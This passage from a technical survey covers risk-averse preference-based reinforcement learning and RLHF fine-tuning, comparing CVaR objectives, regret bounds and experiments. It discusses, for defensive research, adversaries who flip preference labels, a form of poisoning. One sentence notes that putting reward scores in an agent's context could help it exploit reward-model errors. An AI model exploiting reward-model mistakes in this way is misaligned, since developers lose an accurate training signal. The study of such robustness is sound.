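ignoring logarithmic factors. D_P and D_R measure how rich the sets of candidate transition models and rewards are, and m is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities. Because the bound grows with √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, and four times as many episodes halve the bound on it.

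The other factors can be very large. With ten steps, the factor containing α is about 45 at level 0.5 and about 7,000 at level 0.2. The nested objective itself accounts for much of this. In a simpler setting, where the transition probabilities are linear in known features and the agent knows the reward, Chen and colleagues construct an environment in which regret must grow at least as fast as √(K/α^(H−1)). A nested measure can magnify the probability of a bad result at every step, so a mistake about a very rare sequence of events can matter a lot.

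The bound also grows as the slope m shrinks. When one episode is far better than another, people choose it almost every time, so another label provides little information about how much better it is. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has ten steps, totals can differ by 10. At that difference, the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 1/22,000, which multiplies the reward part of the bound by about 150.

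The paper's main text reports no experiments. Even if the algorithm succeeded, it would learn the policy that is best for nested CVaR. In the two-step example at level 0.5, that policy always plays safe and has a static CVaR of 4 instead of 5.

### Scoring whole episodes

RA-PbRL, an algorithm by Zhao and colleagues, describes each complete episode by a list of numerical features that the designer supplies. It takes the episode's reward to be a weighted sum of these features and learns the weights. This drops the assumption that rewards add up over steps.

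The choice of features therefore limits what the agent can learn. In the two-step example, using one feature for each possible payment at each step gives an ordinary additive reward, which rules out square-root utility. If the designer instead used one feature for each of the six possible finished episodes, the weights could represent any trajectory reward, including the square root of the total. But this approach would need more than a million features for an episode with 20 two-way branches, one for each possible outcome.

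The policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions. Zhao and colleagues argue that it must, because the agent gets feedback only on complete episodes and can't tell how much reward it has earned so far. When a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, an agent could estimate its running return from the learned rewards, but a general trajectory reward may not have a running return to estimate.

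In each episode, the algorithm keeps every policy that could still be optimal, given the plausible rewards and transitions. It runs the two policies whose values might differ most and receives a preference between the resulting episodes. Regret counts the shortfall of both policies, so both must improve for regret to stay low.

The algorithm needs a planner that can find the best history-dependent policy for any given reward and transition probabilities. Zhao and colleagues assume one is available and refer to an appendix for the justification. For static CVaR, such a planner exists in principle, since the search over targets also works when backward induction runs over full histories. In practice, the number of histories makes planning difficult. Even their small test problem, with four states, three actions and six steps, allows up to 995,328 histories by the last step. The algorithm also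 has to search over pairs of policies and all plausible models. Zhao and colleagues call it computationally efficient, but they also list its computational complexity as something to improve.

The objectives they allow are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return, provided no single quantile gets a lump of weight. That includes CVaR, where the largest weight is 1/α. For static CVaR, their regret bound is of order

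(S²A H^(3/2) + D) × √K / α,

again ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and D is the number of features. Unlike Chen and colleagues' bound, it does not grow exponentially with the number of steps, unless the number of features does.

The bound for nested CVaR depends on the probability of reaching the state that is hardest to reach. If an agent can reach some state only after ten bad coin tosses in a row, that probability is 1/1,024, and dividing by its square root makes the transition part of the bound 32 times larger. So an exponential factor can still enter the bound through this probability. As printed, the part of the bound that covers learning the reward doesn't grow with √K. The proof seems to drop that factor from one line to the next, so this part is probably too small.

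Zhao and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times on the small test problem at levels from 0.05 to 0.4. They report that RA-PbRL's regret grew at first in proportion to the number of episodes and then more slowly, and that it was lower than that of a risk-neutral algorithm and of Chen and colleagues' algorithm. The comparison by static CVaR is somewhat unfair to Chen and colleagues' algorithm, which optimizes nested CVaR. In the two-step example, that algorithm would keep losing 1 per episode even after learning everything.

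They also trained MuJoCo's half-cheetah, a simulated robot, to run forward using 10,000 preference labels computed from the simulator's reward. Here they replaced the algorithm's exact steps with linear models and gradient descent, so the regret bound no longer applies. None of the labels in these experiments reflected a person's attitude to risk.

### Does it matter how the reward is split into steps?

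Zhao and colleagues criticise Chen and colleagues for splitting an episode's reward into step rewards before measuring risk. They argue that many splits fit the same comparisons, so the risk measure might depend on an arbitrary choice. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that comparisons between clips do not uniquely identify the reward for each step.

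The premise is correct, but a lemma in Zhao and colleagues' own paper shows that the ambiguity is harmless when the reward really is a sum of step rewards. The lemma compares two ways of calculating nested value. One adds step rewards along the way, and the other assigns the total at the end. At any point in an episode,

value from totals = value from step rewards + reward collected so far.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Given the history, the reward collected so far is a known amount, and adding a known amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk measure. At the start of the episode nothing has been collected, so the nested value equals the value computed from totals. The value computed from totals doesn't depend on how the reward is split, so two splits that give every episode the same total give every policy the same nested value.

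For instance, suppose the agent in the two-step example can see which draw occurred. One split gives a reward of 6 for the good draw, while another gives nothing for the draw and adds 6 to the reward that follows a good draw. Under both splits, always playing safe has an equal chance of totaling 4 or 10 before the draw, and its nested CVaR at level 0.5 is 4.

The ambiguity can do harm if it changes the total rewards. When people compare clips of equal length, adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change their predicted choices. But if episodes vary in length, adding 1 favors the longer ones. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because all their episodes have the same number of steps.

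The remaining criticism is that there are some preferences that no additive reward represents. A person with square-root utility has such preferences, at least when the reward is defined on the original state. RA-PbRL has a real advantage in these cases if the designer supplies suitable features.

Zhao and colleagues also object that comparing every episode with an arbitrary reference makes regret grow in proportion to K. This objection applies if the agent must run the reference policy again for each comparison and its shortfall counts as regret. Chen and colleagues collect the reference once and reuse the recording, so its contribution to regret doesn't grow with K.

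A more serious problem affects nested measures in both papers. Zhao and colleagues point out that two policies with the same distribution of total reward will receive the same preferences from people, even if nested CVaR ranks them differently. If people only compare finished episodes, their comparisons give a learner no reason to favour either policy, so any difference in ranking comes from the designer's choice of a nested measure.

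### Static CVaR with a learned reward

Ni and Lai keep additive rewards but aim at static CVaR, so their agent tracks the amount it still needs to reach its target. It can't subtract the true reward at each step, because it never sees it. It subtracts the learned reward instead:

new remaining target = old remaining target − learned reward for this step.

(They first subtract the reference episode's reward at the same step. This shifts every return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.)

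A mistake in the learned reward then does two kinds of damage. It misrepresents what the agent can still earn, as it would for any agent, and it also gives the agent a false account of what it has already earned. Suppose that in the two-step example the agent can see how each draw turns out and has learned the second payments correctly, but may be wrong about what the good draw pays. At level 0.5, it would behave as follows:

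| Learned value of the good draw (truly 6) | What the agent does | CVaR it expects | True CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Always plays safe | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Gambles only after the bad draw | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | Gambles after the bad draw, indifferent after the good one | 5 | 5 or 3 |

In the first row, the agent doesn't gamble after the bad draw, even though it has learned every payment in that branch correctly. In the last row, its target is 10. After the good draw, it calculates that it has already passed the target, so it rates gambling and not gambling equally. If it wrongly breaks the tie in favour of gambling, it always gambles and gets a CVaR of 3. An agent that maximises the mean would gamble in all three cases, because an error about past reward doesn't affect its choices.

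To bound the regret, Ni and Lai hold the agent's actual behaviour fixed, including any mistakes in its remaining target, and bound how much the learned reward overstates the CVaR of that behaviour. They can therefore compare the learned and true rewards on the same distribution of episodes. The overstatement is at most the average uncertainty about an episode's total reward, using the weights that CVaR puts on the worst episodes. These weights average 1 but can reach 1/α for a single episode.

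According to Ni and Lai, their 2026 conference paper, *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, introduced the comparison with a fixed reference for static CVaR. It assumed that nobody tampers with the labels and studied how many samples and comparisons the learner needs. Their September 2026 preprint allows only one comparison per episode and bounds cumulative regret when an adversary flips up to C labels.

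The adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it. A flipped label does the most damage when the episode differs from the reference in a way the learner has little data on, because few other labels contradict it. The algorithm therefore measures how unfamiliar each comparison is before receiving the label, and gives very unfamiliar ones less weight. This limits the damage any one flip can do, but it also slows learning from honest labels about unfamiliar episodes.

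With known transition probabilities and total rewards on a fixed scale, the resulting regret bound has the leading terms

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where d is the number of reward features and κ, like m earlier, is the smallest slope of the choice curve. Honest noise costs a factor of 1/√α, or about 2.2 at level 0.2. Flipped labels cost a factor of 1/α, which is 5, because errors may fall on the very episodes that CVaR weights most. For a fixed number of flips, the second term doesn't grow with K. But if the adversary can flip a fixed share of labels, such as 1%, then C grows with K and the bound no longer guarantees that the average shortfall disappears. The designer also has to supply a valid upper limit on C in advance.

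If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, the bound gains a term that grows with √K/α. Ni and Lai explain the stronger dependence on α using the example of a return that is 0 with a small probability p and 1 otherwise. If p is at most α, the CVaR is 1 − p/α. At α = 0.2, an error of one percentage point in p therefore changes the CVaR by 0.05.

### How well the weighting worked

Ni and Lai tested their method on an artificial problem with two steps. The agent chooses one of nine controllers, and one of four outcomes then occurs at random. They set α at 0.2 and ran ten trials of 6,000 episodes each. They flipped up to 20 labels per trial, or at most one in 300, and tried four ways of choosing which ones.

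The main comparison was with a version that also allows for flipped labels but weights all labels equally. The table gives the range of average total regret across the four attacks.

| | Weighted labels | Unweighted labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known transition probabilities | 2,603–2,700 | 5,367–5,505 |
| Unknown transition probabilities | 3,559–3,630 | 5,943–6,026 |

With known transitions, the weighted method lost about 0.44 per episode on average, compared with about 0.9 for the unweighted method. The weighted method had lower regret in all ten trials under every attack.

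This shows that weighting guards against flips better than widening the margin of error for all labels, but not that guarding against flips reduces regret. A third method, which ignores the possibility of flipped labels, sometimes had lower regret than either, because its set of plausible rewards is smaller and it explores less. However, it was less reliable. With known transitions, its set contained the true reward throughout only eight of ten trials with 60 flips, and none with 80. The two guarded methods kept the true reward in their sets in every trial.

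The experiment also leaves the most distinctive part of the method largely untested. As Ni and Lai describe the problem, the agent makes its only real choice before chance has produced an outcome, so it doesn't have to act on a remaining target that it updated with mistaken rewards. Testing that would require later choices where the best action depends on earlier rewards, as in the two-step example. The planner is another obstacle to larger tests, because the theory assumes that it finds the best combination of reward, target and policy exactly. In the experiment with known transitions, Ni and Lai did this by enumerating the policies.

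### Caution about the reward itself

An agent may also be uncertain because it has seen too few comparisons. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) applies CVaR to this kind of uncertainty. The agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes and comparisons.

Comparison data sets often cover some behaviours much better than others. If a policy always does nearly the same thing, people will compare its typical episode many times, but if it behaves differently each time, each episode may appear in only a few comparisons. A plain Bradley–Terry fit gives each episode a single score and does not record how much evidence supports that score.

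Xu and colleagues define an episode's reward as the log-odds that it beats an average episode, and they represent uncertainty about its chance of winning with a beta distribution. The distribution's two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. Suppose one episode won 3 of 4 comparisons with average episodes, and another won 300 of 400. With a uniform prior, their estimated chances of winning are 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.02. A neural network learns to predict the two parameters for each episode. The algorithm uses them to adjust the rewards, then trains a second model to generate a distribution of rewards instead of a single number.

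Xu and colleagues prove that their rule for adjusting the rewards converges to the most probable set of rewards, if one exists. This guarantee covers the reward estimates but does not bound the policy's regret. The policy depends only on the current state, and training improves it using the CVaR of a learned return distribution. In their maze example, the agent takes a longer route with well-tested rewards over a shorter one that people compared less often. They report that the method outperforms others in maze and robot-control tasks, especially in the worst cases, and that it also works for language models.

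Their account of CVaR contains two errors. Their printed formula takes the highest reweighted average instead of the lowest, which would select the best episodes rather than the worst. They also choose CVaR partly for its time consistency, but static CVaR is not time consistent. If the agent recomputes CVaR of the future return at each state, as their description suggests, it will in general optimise neither static nor nested CVaR.

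Uncertainty about rewards differs from risk in outcomes, even when both produce the same CVaR. Suppose one action is the familiar gamble on 0 or 10. Another always leads to the same result, but the learner doesn't know whether people value that result at 0 or 10 and considers both equally likely. At level 0.5, both actions have a CVaR of 0. More comparisons would settle the value of the second action but would not change the odds of the gamble.

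The two also behave differently across many copies of an agent. If 1,000 copies take the gamble, they earn about 5 on average. If they take the other action, either all earn 10 or all earn 0. Caution about a reward that might be wrong can therefore make sense even for people who don't mind gambling, because one mistake affects every episode. Caution that comes only from a lack of data should also fade as data accumulates, while a person's aversion to gambles should not. Xu and colleagues' return distribution can contain both kinds of uncertainty, so a single value of α controls the agent's attitude to both.

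The online algorithms of Chen and colleagues and of Ni and Lai treat uncertainty about the reward in the opposite way. Their agents avoid known gambles but plan with the most favourable reward that still fits the labels. Offered a choice between a sure 4 and an untried action worth somewhere between 0 and 10, such an agent tries the new action, because it might be worth 10. This makes sense if the agent can learn from its mistakes and they do little harm. But a low regret bound for CVaR doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave cautiously during training. An agent that can't collect more data, like Xu and colleagues', gains nothing from exploring, so assuming the worst makes more sense.

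### Who sets the level of risk?

In all four methods, the designer sets the level of risk. Chen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Ni and Lai give the algorithm α as an input, and Xu and colleagues fix the risk level in the objective. People's comparisons determine the reward, or how sure the learner is of it, but not how strongly the agent should avoid bad outcomes.

In the two-step example, α alone determines whether an agent with static CVaR always plays safe, gambles only after a 0 or always gambles. Labels on finished episodes carry no information about α, so more feedback can't correct a badly chosen α. The regret bounds don't reflect the mistake either, because they measure the shortfall from the best policy for the α the designer chose.

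A level set by the designer can still be appropriate. Zhao and colleagues mention responses from a language model that harm only a minority of users. How much extra weight those users should get is a question of policy, and the person comparing two responses may have no special authority to answer it. The same is true of a safety standard for vehicles. In such cases, the agent is following the designer's standard, so it would be misleading to say that it has learned people's aversion to risk.

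Setting the level separately can also count the same risk aversion twice. Suppose the learner scores totals of 0, 4 and 10 by their square roots, because the people who supplied the labels had square-root utility and their labeling errors happened to reveal it. The agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a 75% chance of 10, with nothing else at stake.

| Criterion | Sure 4 | 75% chance of 10 | Choice |
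| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected square root | 2 | 2.37 | Gamble |
| CVaR at 0.5 of the payment | 4 | 5 | Gamble |
| CVaR at 0.5 of the square root | 2 | 1.58 | Sure 4 |

The people would take the gamble, and so would an agent that applied CVaR to the payments. But an agent that applies CVaR to the learned scores refuses it, because the scores already include some risk aversion and CVaR adds more. To match people's own attitudes here, a designer should maximise the expected score. To impose a separate standard, the designer should apply CVaR to the quantity the standard concerns, such as money or injuries, if the learner can measure it.

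If a developer instead estimated α from people's choices between open gambles, none of these regret bounds would account for the error in that estimate. In the two-step example, a small error would be harmless if the true α were 0.6, because the best plan is the same for all nearby values. If the true α were near 0.42 or 0.92, a small error could change what the agent does.

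## Risk-averse fine-tuning of language models and agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice can depend on all the text so far. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, treat this as a Markov decision process whose states are texts and whose actions are the possible next tokens. Each action simply adds the chosen token to the text, and the whole response receives a single reward at the end. Because the policy already sees the history and the reward already covers the whole trajectory, some of the difficulties that risk aversion poses for other agents do not arise.

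### When risk aversion changes the best response

If the scores are exactly right and nothing after a response can change its value, the model can always give the top-scoring response to each prompt, and no other policy will score higher on any prompt. This policy therefore maximises every monotone risk measure, meaning one that never falls when some returns rise and none drop. CVaR is monotone at every level, so a model that maximises it can behave exactly like one that maximises the mean.

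The mean minus a multiple of the variance can fall when outcomes improve, so a model that maximises it might give worse answers to easy prompts than it could.

Risk can matter once training penalises the model for moving away from the starting model, because the best policy then still chooses among responses at random. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, scored 0 and 10, and the starting model gives each half the time. With a penalty coefficient of β = 10, standard RLHF raises the probability of the better response to 73%. Maximising the CVaR of the score at level 0.5, minus the same penalty, raises it to 88%. Above one half, each extra percentage point adds 0.2 to the CVaR but only 0.1 to the mean, so the best policy under CVaR moves further from the starting model.

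The result is different if the CVaR also covers the penalty. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, apply CVaR to the penalised score,

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

The policy with the highest average G has a known form, which is also the solution to standard RLHF:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into G gives β ln Z(x), which does not depend on the response. In the example, the good response has a penalised score of 10 − 10 ln(0.731/0.5) and the bad one has 0 − 10 ln(0.269/0.5), and both equal 6.2.

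The usual RLHF solution, π*, gives every response to a prompt the same penalised score, so its CVaR equals its mean at every level α. No policy's CVaR can exceed its mean, and no policy has a higher mean than π*, so π* is optimal at every α. It remains optimal if the CVaR pools all prompts, because spreading a prompt's penalised scores around their mean cannot reduce the expected shortfall below any fixed target. With pooling, however, other policies may do worse than π* on easy prompts and still tie with it.

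Changing α in Liu and colleagues' objective should in principle have no effect, but in practice it can, because a neural network shares its parameters across prompts and training stops before reaching the exact optimum. The level α may then determine which errors training reduces first.

Errors in the reward model are another source of risk, so a risk-averse model may favor a response whose score is more certain. The value of a response may also depend on events outside the text, such as whether a program runs or how a user reacts. The outcome is then uncertain even after the response is chosen, as in the two-step example.

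### Pooling prompts or treating each one separately

The two-step example also shows that pooling prompts in the risk measure can change the best policy. Suppose hard prompts contribute 0 to the score and easy ones contribute 6, in equal numbers. A cautious response adds 4 to either, while a bold one adds 0 or 10, depending on how the user reacts. If we compute CVaR at level 0.5 separately for each prompt, the cautious response is always better. If we pool the prompts, the best policy gives bold responses to hard prompts and cautious ones to easy prompts. The right response to a hard prompt then depends on what other users ask. The model needs no extra memory to follow this policy, because it can read the prompt.

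Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm samples a batch of prompts, generates a response to each, pools the responses, and trains only on the lowest-scoring ones. To avoid learning only from failures, it starts with a model already trained on good examples. It uses the whole batch at first, then gradually reduces the share it keeps to α.

The experiments used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. The models had to continue film reviews positively or online text without toxicity. Existing classifiers scored the continuations, so the experiments did not involve learning a reward from people. The table gives average scores on the hardest prompts, and higher scores are better.

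| Task and model | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 results average three training runs. The gains on toxicity are large compared with the variation between runs, but the gain on film reviews is less certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The GPT-J result comes from a single run that covered 70% of the training data. The generated text also became slightly less natural. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of good text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4.

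These are averages over difficult prompts, not over the worst responses, so they do not measure CVaR directly. Chaudhary and colleagues also report that their method beat standard RLHF across all prompts. A standard policy trained to its exact optimum would by definition have the highest average penalised score, so the improvement suggests that standard training had not reached that optimum, or that the risk-averse model moved further from its starting point.

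Liu and colleagues treat each prompt separately and make α an input to the model, so a user can choose its value after training. A second network predicts the CVaR target for each prompt and level. The chosen α adjusts a small set of parameters in the attention layers that adds about 1% to the model's size. They trained the model at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between.

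The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters. On a task that asks for harmless responses, the adjustable model nearly matched models trained separately for each test level. At level 0.2, it reached a CVaR of 8.54, against 8.58 for the model trained for that level. The untrained model reached 0.98 when the prompt described the desired level.

The same experiment raises doubts about how much an adjustable level is needed. The next table includes models that Liu and colleagues trained at a fixed level with Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

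| Training level | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Adjustable | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The model trained at 0.1 does better than the one trained at 0.9 even when tested on CVaR at 0.8, which is close to the average. We would expect the opposite if risk aversion lowered near-average performance on this task. Concentrating on bad responses probably made training more effective. On film reviews, the model trained at 0.9 does better at level 0.8, scoring 0.89 against 0.79, but the standard deviations are about 0.25.

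### Limiting harm separately

If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, a harmful response can still score well by being helpful. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) therefore learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm, then maximises the reward while limiting the average cost. Because the limit applies only to the average, many very safe responses can still offset a few dangerous ones.

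Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions, pooled across prompts and responses. Their aim is stochastic dominance, which here means that the new model's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any quantile. They require

∫ from 0 to 1 of (Q₀(q) − Q(q))+ dq ≥ κ,

where Q₀(q) and Q(q) are the costs at quantile q under the starting model and the new one, and κ is the required improvement.

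This formula adds up the improvements across quantiles but leaves out the quantiles that get worse. Suppose the starting model's responses always cost 5, while the new model's cost 0 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. The improvement is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the new model passes with κ = 4, although its average cost has doubled to 10. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the worsening to vanish, and say that it typically approaches zero near the end of training. They also allow different weights on different quantiles. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of costs, as CVaR does, would rule out the new model in this example.

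The experiments compared several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using human comparisons of helpfulness and harm from the BeaverTails data set. With CVaR weights, 97% of responses were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the starting model. Equal weights gave 92% and weighting a single quantile gave 88%, both below Safe RLHF. The CVaR version also had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF and did worse on helpfulness. Training and the safety evaluation used the same cost model.

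A more independent test used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One version that puts extra weight on high costs was less harmful than Safe RLHF in 30.4% of comparisons and more harmful in 20.7%, with ties in the rest. The CVaR version was less harmful in 28.6% and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Risk over tokens and over opponents

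The formula for π* also allows training without a separate reward model. Rearranging it gives r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x). When people compare two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so direct preference optimisation (DPO) can fit the policy directly to their choices.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, add a term to DPO that measures risk token by token. At each point in a response, they consider the next tokens that the starting model might choose and compute

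ln( π₀(token | text) / π(token | text) ).

The average of this quantity is a standard measure of how far the new model has drifted from the starting model. Zhang and colleagues replace the average with CVaR or the entropic risk measure and add up the results over the response. This controls the risk of a large departure from the starting model, whether or not people would dislike the resulting text.

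Their reasons for using a nested measure are weaker for language models than for other agents. They note that a static measure may require a history-dependent policy, but a language model's policy already depends on history. Nesting also has less effect, because only the choice of token is random. Once the model has chosen a token, the next text is certain, so applying a risk measure to the value of that text changes nothing.

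Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy on human comparisons and less drift than earlier methods in experiments with GPT-2 Large and two Pythia models. On the AlpacaEval instructions, their best version had a length-corrected win rate of 55.7% against a GPT-4 model, compared with 44.7% for DPO and 53.0% for the better of two token-level methods without a risk measure. The judge was an assistant based on Pythia-12B. People would be unlikely to prefer a small Pythia model to GPT-4 this often, so the numbers are more useful for comparing the training methods than for judging the quality of the responses.

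Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each tries to produce the response people are more likely to prefer. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) makes the players risk-averse. Suppose response A has a 60% chance of winning against anything the opponent might write, while response B always wins against half of the opponent's responses but has only a 30% chance against the other half. B wins more often on average (65%), but the CVaR of its winning chance at level 0.5 is 30%, so a risk-averse player chooses A.

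Horwitz and colleagues consider risk over the opponent's responses, over groups such as annotators or types of harm, over prompts, and over the response pairs used for training. Risk over opponents or groups changes the solution of the game, but risk over prompts or training pairs does not, because the training loss is a squared error that can reach zero for all of them at once. Here too, giving some errors more weight affects a real training run without changing the ideal policy.

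Horwitz and colleagues report better safety with no statistically significant drop in how often people prefer the model. The main version of their method accounts for risk over the opponent's responses. Accounting for risk over annotators would address a different problem, since a response that wins 60% of the time may please everyone slightly or offend a consistent minority.

Estimating risk from a few samples can introduce a systematic error, because applying a nonlinear function to an average gives a different result from averaging the function's values. A correction by Horwitz and colleagues reduced the remaining squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in a small artificial game with 15 samples per step.

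### Agents that act over many steps

Chaudhary, Liu, Zhang, Chittepu and their colleagues all evaluate single responses. An agent that uses tools or talks to a user for many turns faces a random environment, so its best action can again depend on earlier results. As in the two-step example, suppose an agent sells two items for a user. The first brings 0 or 6 with equal chance. For the second, the agent can accept a fixed offer of 4 or hold an auction that brings 0 or 10. If the agent can read the first result in its context, it can follow the plan with the highest CVaR at level 0.5.

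Long tasks may not fit in the context, so developers shorten or summarise it. Suppose the summary omits the first result with probability q, whatever the result was. The best the agent can do is to play safe whenever the result is missing. Its CVaR is then

5 − q,

which falls from 5 with a complete record to 4 with none. If the agent instead treats a missing result as a 0, it holds the auction and gets 5 − 2q. An agent that always loses the record and makes this mistake has a CVaR of 3, less than if it had played safe throughout.

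A summary for a CVaR agent must keep both the target and the running return, though it doesn't need to keep every event. Without the target, the agent may recompute CVaR after a first sale that brought nothing, accept the 4, and do as badly as if it had forgotten the result of that sale.

The running return is easy to record when it is an amount of money. In many tasks, though, the context contains only events, such as a failed test or an annoyed reply, and not the reward model's scores, so the agent has to estimate its return so far. A developer could add the scores to the context, but this might make it easier for the agent to learn and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

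Even a complete context doesn't help if training scores each turn separately. An agent that maximises the average payment per turn always holds the auction. An agent that maximises the CVaR of each turn's payment at level 0.5 always accepts the 4. In both cases, the first result has no effect on the second turn's training signal. Over many turns, the losses can become large, as they did when nested CVaR valued ten coin tosses at 0.

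### Where an episode ends

When a model writes a single response, the episode ends with the response, but an agent that works for months has no such natural boundary. The developer could treat each task, all the agent's work for one user, or its entire deployment as an episode. This choice determines which total reward the agent is risk-averse about.

Suppose every task offers the same choice between a fixed 4 and an auction for 0 or 10, and the results are independent. The table shows the CVaR of the total at level 0.5.

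| Episode | Always take the 4 | Always hold the auction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One task | 4 | 0 |
| One user with 10 tasks | 40 | 37.7 |
| A deployment with 100 tasks | 400 | 460 |

The auction becomes the better fixed policy when there are 16 or more tasks, because good and bad results partly cancel. The reward and the level α are the same in every row, so readers cannot tell how cautious the agent will be if the designer reports only α.

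A longer episode also lets one person's gains offset another's losses. If the 100 tasks belong to 100 different users, about half of them get nothing from the auctions. The company that runs the agent may care about the total, but each user cares about one result. (Pooling prompts, as Chaudhary and colleagues do, is different. It puts each response into a common distribution but does not add the scores together.)

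The agent's memory can make this worse. Suppose the two sales in the earlier example belong to different users. If the agent maximises the CVaR of the combined total at level 0.5, it gambles with the second user's item after a bad result for the first user, and accepts the 4 after a good one. The second user has no reason to want the agent's choice to depend on a stranger's result, so each episode should usually cover only one user.

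The right episode boundary is less clear for a single user. Someone who sells items every week might care about the yearly total, while one who needs rent money might care about this week's. Imas's experiments suggest that people draw their own boundaries, since they respond differently to losses they regard as settled. So a developer who ends the episode whenever a conversation closes may choose a different boundary from the user's.

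With exponential utility, the boundary doesn't affect the agent's choice. At λ = 0.1, each auction is worth 3.80 to the agent however many others come before or after it, so the agent always takes the 4. This no longer holds if the results are linked, for example because the same mistake affects every auction. Exponential utility also makes the agent forgo the benefit of spreading risk, so over 100 tasks it accepts 400 instead of auctions that bring 500 on average.

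### Risk attitudes of existing models

Language models also show attitudes to risk when asked to choose. These attitudes need not come from a risk-averse training objective. If human raters prefer cautious financial advice, a model trained to maximise its expected score will learn to recommend safe investments.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models, from Llama 3.1 to Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investments. Each question gave the expected return μ and standard deviation σ of two portfolios, both in per cent, and the model had to answer with one letter. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the value

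μ − k(σ² + μ²),

where a larger k means greater aversion to risk. This form avoids the problem with some random-utility models in which more risk-averse people seem less likely to choose the safe option.

All 12 models were risk-averse, with k between about 0.003 and 0.011. A portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation is as attractive as one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation when k is 5/875, or about 0.0057. The fitted values imply that eight models would choose the riskier portfolio and four, including GPT-4o, the safer one. A user who delegates this decision without stating a preference would therefore get different investments from different models.

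The models almost never chose a portfolio that was worse in both respects, and their rankings rarely formed cycles. But the strength of their preferences was unstable. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the original two, and when two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. The models had to answer immediately, so the answers do not show what a model would choose after working through the problem.

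Buchanan and Foster also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to change its attitude to risk. They targeted a nearly risk-neutral k of 0.0001 and a more cautious k of 0.0045, and report that the model's choices closely matched both. They calculated the desired odds directly from the formula, so the model did not have to infer the attitude from human comparisons.

There is less evidence on how preference training affects risk attitudes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) compares pre-trained, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained models and finds that standard utility functions fit the choices of instruction-tuned models, while the choices of pre-trained and RLHF-trained models depart from every utility model it considers. Buchanan and Foster did not compare the finished models they measured with versions from before preference training, so their results cannot show whether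 RLHF caused the aversion they found.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tests models in a setting closer to an agent's, because its tasks reveal information in stages. In one task, a model guides a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind. In another, it invests in a market whose condition it must infer from noisy signals. The model first states how risky the situation is, then decides. Some models kept a consistent risk attitude across tasks. However, the study measures how decisions depend on the model's current assessment of risk, whereas an agent that is risk-averse about its total return must also consider what it has already gained or lost.
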